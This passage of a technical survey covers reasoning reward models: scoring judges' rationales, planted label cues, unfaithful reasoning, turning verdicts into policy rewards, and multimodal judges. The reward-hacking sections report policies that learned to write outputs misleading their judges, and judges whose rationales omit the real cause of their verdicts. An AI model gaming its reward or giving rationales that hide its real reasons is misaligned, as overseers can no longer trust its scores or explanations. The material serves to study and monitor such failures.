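
*R-Align* (2026) found a similar split by comparing whole rationales with reference explanations. Training an 8B Qwen3 model on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on PPE's human preferences by 1.5 points but lowered the quality of its reasoning.

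### Scoring a rationale without human reasons

Human reasons are expensive to collect. DeCert, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, uses language models to check a rationale against the prompt and the responses instead. It gives three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Soundness** is high if the evidence supports each claim and each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion that rests on a false claim gets that claim's low score.
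- **Coverage** is the share of important issues that the rationale addresses with valid claims. A separate model lists up to six such issues without seeing the rationale or the verdict.
- **Decision support** is high if the verified conclusions are enough to settle the verdict.

Decision support depends on how much weight each criterion carries. For science and coding questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If the rationale leaves a criterion open, DeCert assumes that it favours the other response. Suppose a rationale establishes that A is better on correctness and instructions and leaves the rest open. Then

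margin = 0.40 + 0.25 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.30

decision support = (1 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.65

DeCert gives a rationale 0.40 if it establishes only that A is correct and B is wrong, although most readers would consider that enough to settle the matter. The score rises to 0.70 if the rationale adds that the other criteria are tied. A judge that DeCert will score should therefore state which criteria are tied.

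The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three measures, so a very low value on one of them lowers the overall score. The rationale that called five minutes correct scored 0.232 for soundness, 0.500 for coverage and 1.000 for decision support, which gives 0.488 overall. Another rationale for the same verdict identified the conversion error and scored 0.981.

To test the scores, Sun and colleagues damaged judgments in three ways and counted how often each score fell noticeably:

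| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Each score mainly catches one kind of damage, which is good evidence that the properties need separate tests. The overall score also gives false alarms, falling for 20.5% of judgments after the researchers added true but irrelevant details. Coverage is the weakest part because it relies on GPT-4o-mini to list the important issues, and the model found only 29% of those in a human-annotated reference set.

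DeCert then turns the scores into training data. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o writes three judgments and Qwen3-8B writes five. If some verdicts are right and some wrong, the best right judgment and the worst wrong one become a DPO pair. If all the verdicts are right, the best and worst rationales form a pair, provided their scores differ by more than 0.25. The two light-travel rationales qualify, with a gap of 0.493, whereas training on verdicts alone could not rank one above the other because both verdicts are right.

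| Model | Training data selected by | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DeCert | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeCert | 76.2% | 52.0% |

The gains are modest, at about 3 to 4 points, but the training needs no human explanations and only about 8,000 DPO pairs. In the rationales, the share of reasons whose conclusion didn't follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, though 25.1% still claimed that a response was more correct without giving evidence.

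Sun and colleagues also changed an important fact in one response in each of 1,000 pairs. The Llama judge updated its assessment of that fact in 88.9% of cases, compared with 64.5% before training. Its rationales evidently depend on what the responses contain, but the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that its verdicts depend on its rationales.

### Misleading labels

Planting a known cue that may sway a verdict can help catch a rationale that leaves out the verdict's real cause. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had a language model write two paraphrases of the same summary and labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older program. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then compared the paraphrases with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or a meaningless badge. In a fifth condition, the models saw the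 swapped labels first and the true ones afterwards.

When the researchers corrected the labels but left the texts the same, ordinary judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Telling the judges to first consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely helped, as they still changed 76% to 82%. When one summary contained padding, this instruction made the judges more likely to favour the padded summary.

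A stricter procedure, Proof-Before-Preference, reduced the changes to between 5% and 22%. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations but no verdict. It then scores the summaries using only these notes, which it can no longer edit, and the scores determine the winner. Some of the stability comes from ties, which are the right answer for paraphrases. This procedure returned ties for 82% to 94% of equivalent summaries, while ordinary judges almost never did.

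Other results in the paper are harder to interpret. The explanations reportedly changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the verdict stayed the same. The paper's formula would give the two explanations a cosine similarity of around −0.5 to −0.6, which would be strange for two texts about the same summaries. Ordinary judges also followed the true labels but not the swapped ones, although a label's influence shouldn't depend on whether it is true. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the large difference between procedures is more convincing than the individual figures.

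*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) compared how often different model families mention such cues. Open-weight models occasionally mentioned them, while closed models such as Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini did so less often but were no less biased.

A rationale that doesn't mention a cue can still affect the verdict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a label might make the judge look harder for faults in one response, and the judge might then base its verdict on those faults. Pan and colleagues describe something similar in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning changes their answers without stating the real reasons. Several reasoning reward models, including RRM and half of the RM-R1 family, start from models of this kind.

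### Why rewarding the verdict may leave the reasoning idle

Suppose one judge forms a first impression that is right 80% of the time, then writes a rationale to fit it. Another starts with a random guess, checks the responses and ends up right 80% of the time. Rewarding only the verdict gives both judges the same average reward, so it does not favour the one whose reasoning determined its verdict. Training on this reward encourages reasoning only where it makes the verdict more accurate than the first impression.

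Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token k, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability p_k of its eventual answer. With p_T as the probability after all T tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

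CIR = (1/T) × Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If a judge gives its verdict a probability of 0.93 at the start and 0.95 at the end, the JS term is at most about 0.001, and the rationale hardly matters. If the probability stays at 0.50 for the first half of the rationale and then jumps to 0.95, the JS terms for that half are each 0.14, and CIR is about 0.07.

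The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 of them. On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little causal importance and an outside reader could learn little about the answer from it, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, the model trained with reasoning was about 18 points more accurate.

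This work studied tasks such as rotating matrices and solving small sudokus, not reward models. The researchers preferred tasks with more than two possible answers, whereas a judge choosing between A and B has only two. The argument about the reward still applies to RM-R1 and similar judges, because they also learn mainly from whether the final verdict is right. How often their reasoning has no effect on that verdict remains to be measured.

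On the puzzles, training the model to imitate just 64 worked examples from o3-mini before reinforcement learning raised CIR to about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them. Adding CIR to the reward also raised it, with no clear loss of accuracy.

Training examples should reason towards the answer rather than start from it. In *JPO* (2026), which predicts criminal sentences, a teacher model that saw the real judgment wrote explanations that worked backwards from it. Requiring the teacher to reason forwards from the facts improved the trained model's predictions and made the model more likely to change them when the facts changed.

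A verdict reached early can still depend on the reasoning. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order, on fact-checking. The model settled on a verdict within a few steps, but that verdict still depended strongly on the quality of the justification. When the researchers forced a wrong verdict, the model wrote a justification for the right one in 44% of cases.

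### When an unfaithful rationale is still useful

A developer who needs only accurate verdicts may reasonably not care whether the rationales are good explanations, because a rationale with a false claim or an unusual reason can still direct the judge to the right part of a response.

If the same judge is more accurate with its rationale than when it answers at once, the rationale must be changing some verdicts. But a rationale can also change many verdicts with little gain in accuracy. F/S-RM's reasoning, for example, changed 307 of 700 verdicts on JudgeBench for a net gain of only 53 correct verdicts.

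The benefit also varies a lot between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent without an explanation, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved on difficult comparisons. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, asking for rationales raised average agreement with people by 1.4 points when judges assessed all five criteria together, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each separately. Much of the increase came from three weak judges that gave readable verdicts more often, while six of the other nine got worse.

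Accurate verdicts are no longer enough once people read the rationales to audit a judge or decide whether to trust it. A reader who believed the light-travel rationale would conclude that five minutes was a correct answer.

### A checking procedure

A developer can test all four properties on 100 to 200 labelled pairs from the intended task:

1. Run the judge with and without rationales. If accuracy is the same and no one will read the rationales, leave them out.
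2. Hide the verdicts and any sentence that names the winner, and have someone infer each verdict from the rationale. Count right and wrong verdicts separately.
3. Take the right verdicts and check the claims that decide them. Count every judgment that rests on a false one.
4. Have someone write down the main reasons for each preference before seeing the rationales, then count how many of them the judge found. Look at unmatched reasons by hand, since some will be valid.
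5. Cut each rationale at the start, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and ask for the verdict each time. If the probabilities barely move, the rationale probably isn't driving the verdict.
6. Correct the decisive error in a losing response and see whether the rationale and verdict change. Then restore the response and change only its label, position or length, which should leave the verdict alone.

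If 10 of 100 sampled correct verdicts rest on a false claim, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%, so detecting a small difference between two judges requires a larger sample.

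## Using a reasoning reward model to train a policy

To train a policy with a reasoning judge, a developer has to turn the judge's verdicts into useful rewards and detect when the policy starts to exploit the judge's errors. Policies trained with reasoning judges have improved on questions with known answers. But in the most detailed experiment so far, the highest-scoring policies had learned to mislead the judge.

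### From verdicts to rewards

A pointwise judge can supply the reward directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to score responses from 0 to 9 and used the expected score as the reward:

r = Σ_x x × p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of score x, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to scores 6, 7 and 8, the reward is 7.2. Another response whose most likely score is also 7 might get 6.8, so the two still receive different rewards in GRPO.

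With a pairwise judge, the reward can be the win rate within the group of G responses that the policy wrote for the same prompt:

r = number of wins / (G − 1)

In a group of eight, a response that beats five of its seven rivals gets 5/7, or 0.71. This takes many more judgments than pointwise scoring:

| Responses per prompt | Pointwise | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
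| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

On the same hardware, training with a pairwise judge took Liu and colleagues about six times as long as training with a pointwise one.

Win rates also don't measure absolute quality. If the judge's comparisons don't contradict each other, the eight rewards are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the best response gets an advantage of 1.53 even if all eight are terrible. The average reward is always 0.5 (Liu and colleagues say zero), so it can't show whether the policy is improving. They tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses with GPT-4o's instead.

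Pointwise scores have a different weakness. They can cluster near 0 and 1 when the judge reasons first. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a pointwise judge on HelpSteer3 and used the probability of a positive label as its score. When the judge wrote a rationale first, 42.3% of these probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9. If eight responses all score between 0.990 and 0.998, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so these tiny differences produce advantages as large as widely spread scores would, even if the differences are just noise. Averaging over several rationales helps, but generating them takes more compute.

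### RRC: rewards from rankings

RRC, from August 2026, uses the judge only to compare responses. A response earns 0.1 for every response it beats. The self-competitive version compares it with the other responses in its group, and the anchor-guided version compares it with anchors, which are responses that a frozen reference policy generated in advance.

Comparisons within a group can form a cycle. Suppose that, with eight votes per pair, A beats B by 8 to 0, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3. RRC accepts the clearest results first. The first two imply that A is better than C, so RRC discards the third and ranks them A, B, C. This step added 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 with a 3B judge and 1.9 points with an 8B judge.

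Anchors provide a fixed standard, so the average reward can rise as the policy improves. A long run may need new anchors, though, because the old ones can become too easy to beat. If every response beats all eight, every reward is 0.8 and GRPO has no training signal.

Wang and colleagues write that anchors reduce the number of comparisons, but in their main experiments anchors increased it. They say that comparing all m responses with each other takes on the order of m log m comparisons, although their own formula is m(m − 1)/2. For eight responses, that formula gives 28, while comparing each response with eight anchors takes 64. With groups of eight, only three or fewer anchors would reduce the number of comparisons. With groups of 64, eight anchors would take 512 comparisons instead of 2,016.

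The table shows results for a Llama 3.1 8B policy that reasons before it responds. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 27.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 38.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. All the judges have 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same preference labels.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 33.2% | 42.0% | 8.2 h |
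| Probability of beating one reference response | 35.8% | 41.2% | 10.5 h |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 46.4% | 13.2 h |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4% | 47.8% | 10.6 h |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 48.6% | 11.8 h |

Training with anchors was faster than training with wins within the group, although it needed more comparisons. With anchors, making eight times as many judgments added only 1.2 hours. Eight copies of the judge ran in parallel with policy training, so judging evidently did not limit the speed.

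The gain on MATH-500 is more convincing than the one on AlpacaEval 2, because MATH-500 has known answers, while AlpacaEval 2 relies on a language model's judgment. Extra compute doesn't explain the improvement. With a 3B judge, averaging probabilities over as many judgments as RRC uses gave 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for wins within the group. However, Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, so these figures don't show whether longer training would have made the policies worse.

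### IRPM: learning to score from preferences

The other way to avoid the extra computation that comparisons require is to train a pointwise judge, but preference data contains no scores to learn from. J1's pointwise version was instead trained by rewarding the judge when it gave the better response the higher score. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of scores.

For each training pair, the judge writes four critiques of the chosen response and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. It sees only one response at a time. A score for the chosen response earns +1 if it is above the average for the rejected response, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the average for the chosen one. Here is a made-up example:

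| Response | Scores | Average | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 8, 7, 5, 7 | 6.75 | +1, +1, −1, +1 |
| Rejected | 6, 4, 7, 5 | 5.5 | +1, +1, −1, +1 |

GRPO then computes advantages separately for each response, so the critiques that led to the third scores, 5 and 7, become less likely. If annotators called the chosen response "much better", its scores have to exceed the other response's average by more than one point.

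Song and colleagues tried a seemingly more natural reward, the Bradley-Terry probability σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), averaged over the other group's scores. This reward keeps increasing as the gap between the scores widens, even after the order is right, and GRPO's normalisation amplified the effect. The scores drifted to extremes and training collapsed.

When the 32B model scored each response once, 8.2% of test pairs tied. Averaging two scores per response reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%.

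To compare compute requirements, Song and colleagues trained three kinds of judge from Qwen3-32B on the same data, then used each to train a policy. Each run used eight AMD MI300X GPUs to train the policy and another eight to run the judge.

| Judge | Training the judge | Training the policy | Total | Judging time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 h | 38 h | 59 h | 133 s |
| RM-R1, pairwise | 60 h | 108 h | 168 h | 560 s |
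| IRPM, pointwise | 82 h | 47 h | 129 h | 210 s |

IRPM takes 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, but training a policy with it takes 61 hours less. A developer who trains several policies with IRPM saves that time on each one. Policy training took only 9 hours longer with IRPM than with the scalar model, so most of the extra time IRPM needs compared with the scalar model goes into training the reward model itself.

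Training with IRPM also improved scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, a larger gain than with RRM or an older scalar reward model from Skywork. When IRPM scored each response four times, the policy reached 56.6% and overtook the one trained with RM-R1 with the same amount of judging. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 53.3% to 65.0%. Training it with reference answers had given 66.6%, but took four times as much training data.

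### An experiment with a gold judge

Liu and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether reasoning judges prevent reward hacking on open-ended requests. Since people can't score every response during training, a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, took their place as the "gold" judge:

1. The gold judge scores the responses in about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learn to give the same scores. Some imitate only the score, while the reasoning judges also imitate the gold judge's reasoning and then go through GRPO.
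3. These smaller judges supply the rewards for policies built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. The gold judge scores the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts at intervals throughout training.

If the training judge's scores rise while the gold judge's fall, the policy is hacking the reward.

In step 2, the GRPO reward for a judge depends on its distance from the gold score. If the gold score is s and the judge writes ŝ, then

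reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

An error of one point lowers the reward by only 0.01, while an error of five points lowers it by 0.31. An invalid score receives a reward of −1. GRPO mainly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 existing responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

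| Training judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Poor by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO without distillation | 86.0 | Poor by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation then GRPO | 85.9 | High and rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation then GRPO | 89.3 | High and rising |

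The 4B judge with distillation and the 8B judge without it differ by only 0.05 in agreement, yet the policies trained with them had opposite outcomes. Agreement on existing responses evidently doesn't show how a judge will score the unusual text that a policy learns to write.

Making the non-reasoning judge larger delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Reasoning alone didn't prevent it either, since the gold judge's scores still fell late in training with a 1.7B reasoning judge, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

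### Longer rationales

Liu and colleagues also varied the gold judge's reasoning effort and trained an 8B judge on each set of rationales:

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens | Agreement | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | Better, especially for Qwen2.5 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | Highest gold scores |

Going from 200 to 982 tokens raised agreement by only 3.3 points, but the policies' gold scores were clearly higher on average. (The paper gives exactly the same agreement, 85.99, for the medium-effort judge and the 8B judge without distillation, which may be a coincidence.)

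Training a policy with a high-effort judge took four machines with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each for the policy and another four for the judge. A run of 1,200 steps lasted about 120 hours, which is about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for judging. This total excludes training the judge, for which one pass of imitation took about 10 hours on eight GPUs and every 100 steps of GRPO took about 20 hours on 32.

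### Whether reasoning judges prevent reward hacking

The high-scoring policies had learned to write outputs that misled the gold judge and other judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the trained Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The policies built on Qwen models scored lower than the Llama policy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the problem didn't solve it. Training with a pairwise reasoning judge produced similar results.

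This undermines the claim that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. The policies trained with reasoning judges also raised their scores without getting better at the task, but the gold judge detected the hacking only in the policies trained with non-reasoning judges.

Distillation probably explains much of this. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn its weaknesses, so an output that exploits one judge also works on the other. A judge trained without distillation has more weaknesses that the gold judge doesn't share, so the gold judge can detect outputs that exploit them. If so, the rising gold scores partly reflect weaknesses the two judges share. The experiment didn't test this directly, and it had no independent measure of quality to separate real improvement from deception.

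Reasoning may still make a judge harder to exploit. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before rising sharply, so the successful strategy took a long time to find. Policies trained with these judges also improved on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, but those tests have known answers, so the gains don't rule out hacking on open-ended requests.

### The judge's ability and the policy's

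Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether a judge is safe from hacking as long as it is much more capable than the policy. The experiments used grade-school maths, with policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 8 billion. The judges had no reference answer and did not reason before answering "Yes" or "No" about a solution, so the results apply only indirectly to reasoning judges.

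Wang took the wrong answers that a judge would originally have rejected and measured what share it came to accept during training. The share reached half after about 26 steps for a 0.5B policy with a 3B judge, and after about 90 steps for a 1.5B policy with a 7B judge. The 7B judge had a smaller lead in ability over its policy, so a larger lead did not guarantee slower hacking.

Judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions at the start were fooled less by the end (correlation −0.69 over 12 combinations). Within each model family, the larger judge also did better, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely. Against the 0.5B policy, the share was 37% for a 7B Qwen2.5 judge, 67% for an 8B Llama judge and 85% for a 7B OLMo 2 judge.

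The evidence is limited. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap, and an AI agent ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction. Still, it makes sense to choose a judge for its accuracy on the policy's responses, including wrong ones, not just its size.

### What to monitor during a run

Developers can't detect reward hacking from the training judge's score alone. In Liu and colleagues' pointwise runs, that score approached the maximum with both reasoning and non-reasoning judges. Developers need at least one measure that doesn't depend on a language model's evaluation.

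One option is to mix in questions with known answers and compare the judge's acceptance rate with the policy's true accuracy. In Wang's run with the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Accuracy should be measured on held-out questions, using the policy's most likely answers. In the same setting, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 13 points by step 50 while the accuracy of the most likely answers barely changed, because training had mostly made the policy give its usual answer more consistently.

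With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a small drop may be chance. With 1,000, it is about 1.6 points.

Open-ended requests have no such check, so people have to read some of the responses. Liu and colleagues found the problem in their policies by inspecting about 100 outputs. The other signals in the table are easy to log automatically.

| What to track | Warning sign |
|---|---|
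| Score from a judge of another model family, with a different prompt | It falls behind the training judge's score |
| Speed of improvement | A sudden jump after slow progress |
| Scores within each group | More groups in which all responses tie, or probabilities that are nearly all close to 0 or 1 |
| Malformed or cut-off verdicts | Their share rises as the policy changes |
| Response length | It grows without any gain in checked accuracy |
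| Verdicts after swapping the order, for pairwise judges | More of them change |

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that responses are good, since the same outputs misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. When the score jumps, it is worth reading more responses, even if every judge approves of them.

If the checks show a problem, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before the problem appeared, correct the judge, and resume training. A reasonable first step is to add the misjudged responses, correctly labeled, to the judge's training data. A similar fix worked for Zhao and colleagues' reference-based verifier. The policy may then learn to exploit a different weakness in the judge, so the developer has to keep reading outputs after the fix.

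## Judging images, video and multimodal answers

Some reward models judge text answers about an image or video, such as a number read off a chart. Others judge images or videos generated from a written prompt. Both kinds usually start from a vision-language model, which converts images or sampled video frames into tokens and processes them alongside the text.

A visual judge can misread an image before it starts to reason. Suppose a photo shows seven chairs, two of them occupied, and a user asks how many are free. Response A says five and response B says four. If the judge miscounts the occupied chairs as three, it writes 7 − 3 = 4 and picks B. The subtraction is correct, and further reasoning from the same miscount only makes the wrong choice look better supported.

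Text that comes with an answer can also lead judges to disregard what the image shows. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attaching a plausible explanation to wrong answers lowered the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points, averaged over 14 judges.

### Critiques of answers about images

*MM-RLHF*, from February 2025, used the hybrid of written critique and numerical scoring head to judge answers about images and videos. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking answers to about 30,000 questions, and wrote short reasons for their scores. Training on these reasons directly helped only a little, so GPT-4o was told to expand them into full critiques without adding anything speculative. A 7B vision-language model learned to write the expanded critiques, while its scoring head learned to rank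 the answers using those critiques as input.

The table shows what each ingredient added. In the last column, a question counts as right only if the model correctly orders every pair of answers to that question.

| What the scoring head reads | Pairs right | Questions fully right |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 75% | 50% |
| Critique from a model trained on the short human notes | 79% | 57% |
| Critique from a model trained on the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
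| Human critique, supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

The benefit of critiques depended on the kind of answer. The model's own critiques raised accuracy from 70% to 100% on long answers and from 70% to 92% on video, but lowered it from 79% to 71% on short answers. Human critiques raised accuracy on short answers to 100%. A short answer often depends on one visible detail, so a critique that misreads that detail can easily make the judgment worse.

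Some of this may be chance, because the test has only 170 pairs. The human critiques also make the task easier, since annotators wrote them to explain scores they had already given. The head had also trained on supplied critiques rather than the model's own, which is the mismatch that CLoud was designed to remove. The 87% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a measure of how much the model would gain from more accurate visual perception.

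Averaging the scores from several critiques lowered accuracy, which the developers put down to an occasional inaccurate critique among the samples.

### Learning to judge from text first

Two 7B models from 2025 were trained with reinforcement learning to do visual judging. R1-Reward judges answers about images, and its developers aimed to keep the reinforcement learning stable. UnifiedReward-Think judges both answers and generated images or videos. Unlike its predecessor, UnifiedReward, it writes its reasoning before giving a verdict.

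*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for both versions of UnifiedReward. The reasoning version scores 10.4 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench and 1.4 higher on VL-RewardBench, which both use answers about images. It also leads by 8.4 points on answers about videos, 1.6 on generated images, and 5.1 and 1.2 on two sets of generated videos. The reasoning version had extra training too, so reasoning may account for only part of these gains.

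Training of this kind needs labelled preferences about images and videos, which are expensive to collect. MSRL, from March 2026, gets most of its labels from text instead:

1. The model imitates 40,000 written rationales about text responses. GRPO then trains it on 400,000 text-only preference pairs, with the part that processes images frozen.
2. GPT-5 writes captions for the images and videos in 20,000 multimodal pairs. The captions replace the visuals, and GRPO continues on text alone. Naming the type of task correctly earns an extra reward of 0.2.
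3. The model writes several rationales for a captioned pair. A program keeps only well-formed ones that agree with the majority verdict, and picks the one with the highest confidence. The model then learns to produce both the caption and that rationale from the visuals.
4. GRPO trains the model on 20,000 pairs with the real images and videos. The model now writes its own caption before it reasons.

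Step 3 relies on the majority verdict instead of a human label, so a mistake that the model makes consistently gets through.

Wang and colleagues also trained a scalar model and a plain generative one from the same starting models (InternVL3.5) on the same multimodal pairs:

| Test | Scalar, 4B | Generative, 4B | MSRL, 4B | Scalar, 8B | Generative, 8B | MSRL, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images (VL-RewardBench) | 61.2% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 64.3% | 66.6% | 75.9% |
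| Answers about images (Multimodal RewardBench) | 71.2% | 69.3% | 73.9% | 74.9% | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Answers about videos | 72.2% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 74.5% | 80.6% | 85.5% |
| Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | 69.0% | 62.3% | 70.4% | 72.3% | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| Generated videos (GenAI-Bench) | 76.4% | 75.9% | 80.6% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 81.4% |
| Generated videos (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 73.2% | 71.6% | 78.5% | 76.4% | 78.2% | 80.1% |

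The plain generative model scored lower than the scalar one on all six tests at 4B, and at 8B it still scored lower on generated images and one of the video sets. Expressing the verdict in text evidently doesn't help by itself. MSRL's largest lead over the plain generative model is 13.1 points, on GenAI-Bench videos at 8B, but this is somewhat misleading because both 8B baselines scored well below their 4B versions there. At 4B, the lead on the same videos is 4.7 points.

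Most of the improvement comes from text. Without step 1, the 8B model's score on VL-RewardBench falls from 75.9% to 68.8%. Without step 4 it falls only to 72.6%, which is still 6 points above the plain generative model, even though that model trained on real images. Much of the skill a visual judge needs is apparently a general ability to compare responses. However, no scalar model in the comparison trained on the 400,000 text pairs, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from reasoning and how much from having many more labels.

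It is also unclear how much this training improves a judge's visual perception. On the section of VL-RewardBench that tests for hallucinations (answers that describe things the image doesn't contain), MSRL beat the plain generative model by 15.1 points at 4B but by only 3.7 at 8B. R1-Reward scored 85.7% on that section, higher than either MSRL model. Gemini 3 Pro, with only a prompt, reached 91.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, more than 10 points above the 8B MSRL, so a small trained judge doesn't necessarily replace a strong general model.

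### How preference training can damage perception

In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models for generated images can identify what an image shows. They gave the models one image and two prompts, only one of which fits the image. In a made-up example, the image shows a red cube on a blue ball, and the prompts are "a red cube on a blue ball" and "a blue cube on a red ball". Since there is only one image, its beauty can't influence the choice.

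Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, averaged 89.4% on these tests when it gave the probability of "Yes" to a question about whether the image fits the prompt. HPSv3, a scalar model built from it by training on more than a million preference pairs, averaged 76.5%. The training made the model 10.2 points better at predicting human preferences but 12.9 points worse at understanding images. Its accuracy on spatial relations, for example, fell from 97.0% to 85.9% on one test and from 89.2% to 79.1% on another.

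The likely cause is the training data. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style, sharpness and content, so a model can often pick the winner without checking whether the cube is red. Su and colleagues added pairs with one image and two prompts, which they made from existing visual question sets without new human labels. Their model improved on understanding and preference. Used as a reward for image generators, it raised results on prompts with several objects and relations by an average of 4.0% in best-of-N and 5.5% in reinforcement learning.

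They also tried training the probability of "Yes" directly instead of adding a numerical head. The resulting model kept most of the starting model's visual understanding but predicted preferences about 2 points less accurately. Mahan and colleagues similarly found that keeping the layer that predicts words helped a text judge transfer to new tasks.

None of these models writes a rationale, but a reasoning judge also learns from preference pairs, so its developer should test it the same way before and after training.

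### DeScore: separating reasoning from scoring

A judge that sees a video correctly can still be hard to train if it writes its reasoning and its score as one stretch of text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Think, then Score*, give three reasons:

- **The score is only a word.** If the model writes "3" where "5" was right, GRPO makes "3" less likely, but the update doesn't indicate that the score should be higher.
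- **One reward covers everything.** A careful analysis followed by a wrong score gets the same penalty as the score itself.
- **Longer text makes the updates noisier.** GRPO has to estimate its update from a few sampled outputs, and each extra token adds random variation.

For the third point, they write the contribution of one output of T tokens as

g = A × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

where A is the advantage and s_t is the gradient of token t's log-probability. Given the tokens before it, each s_t averages zero, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up. GRPO's normalisation makes the average of A² equal to 1. If every token contributes a variance of at least G₀, then

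Var(g) ≥ T × G₀

By this bound, the minimum variance for a 2,000-token rationale is ten times that for a 200-token one. The derivation treats A as independent of the tokens, which can only be a rough approximation. If A were fully independent, g would average zero and the model would learn nothing. Still, the training curves support the general point, since accuracy fluctuated much more under GRPO than under the Bradley-Terry loss.

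DeScore, released in May 2026 and built on Qwen3-VL-8B, judges how well a generated video follows its prompt. The model writes a rationale followed by a special token, and a separate scoring head turns the model's internal state at that token into a score. The design resembles CLoud's, but the training is different.

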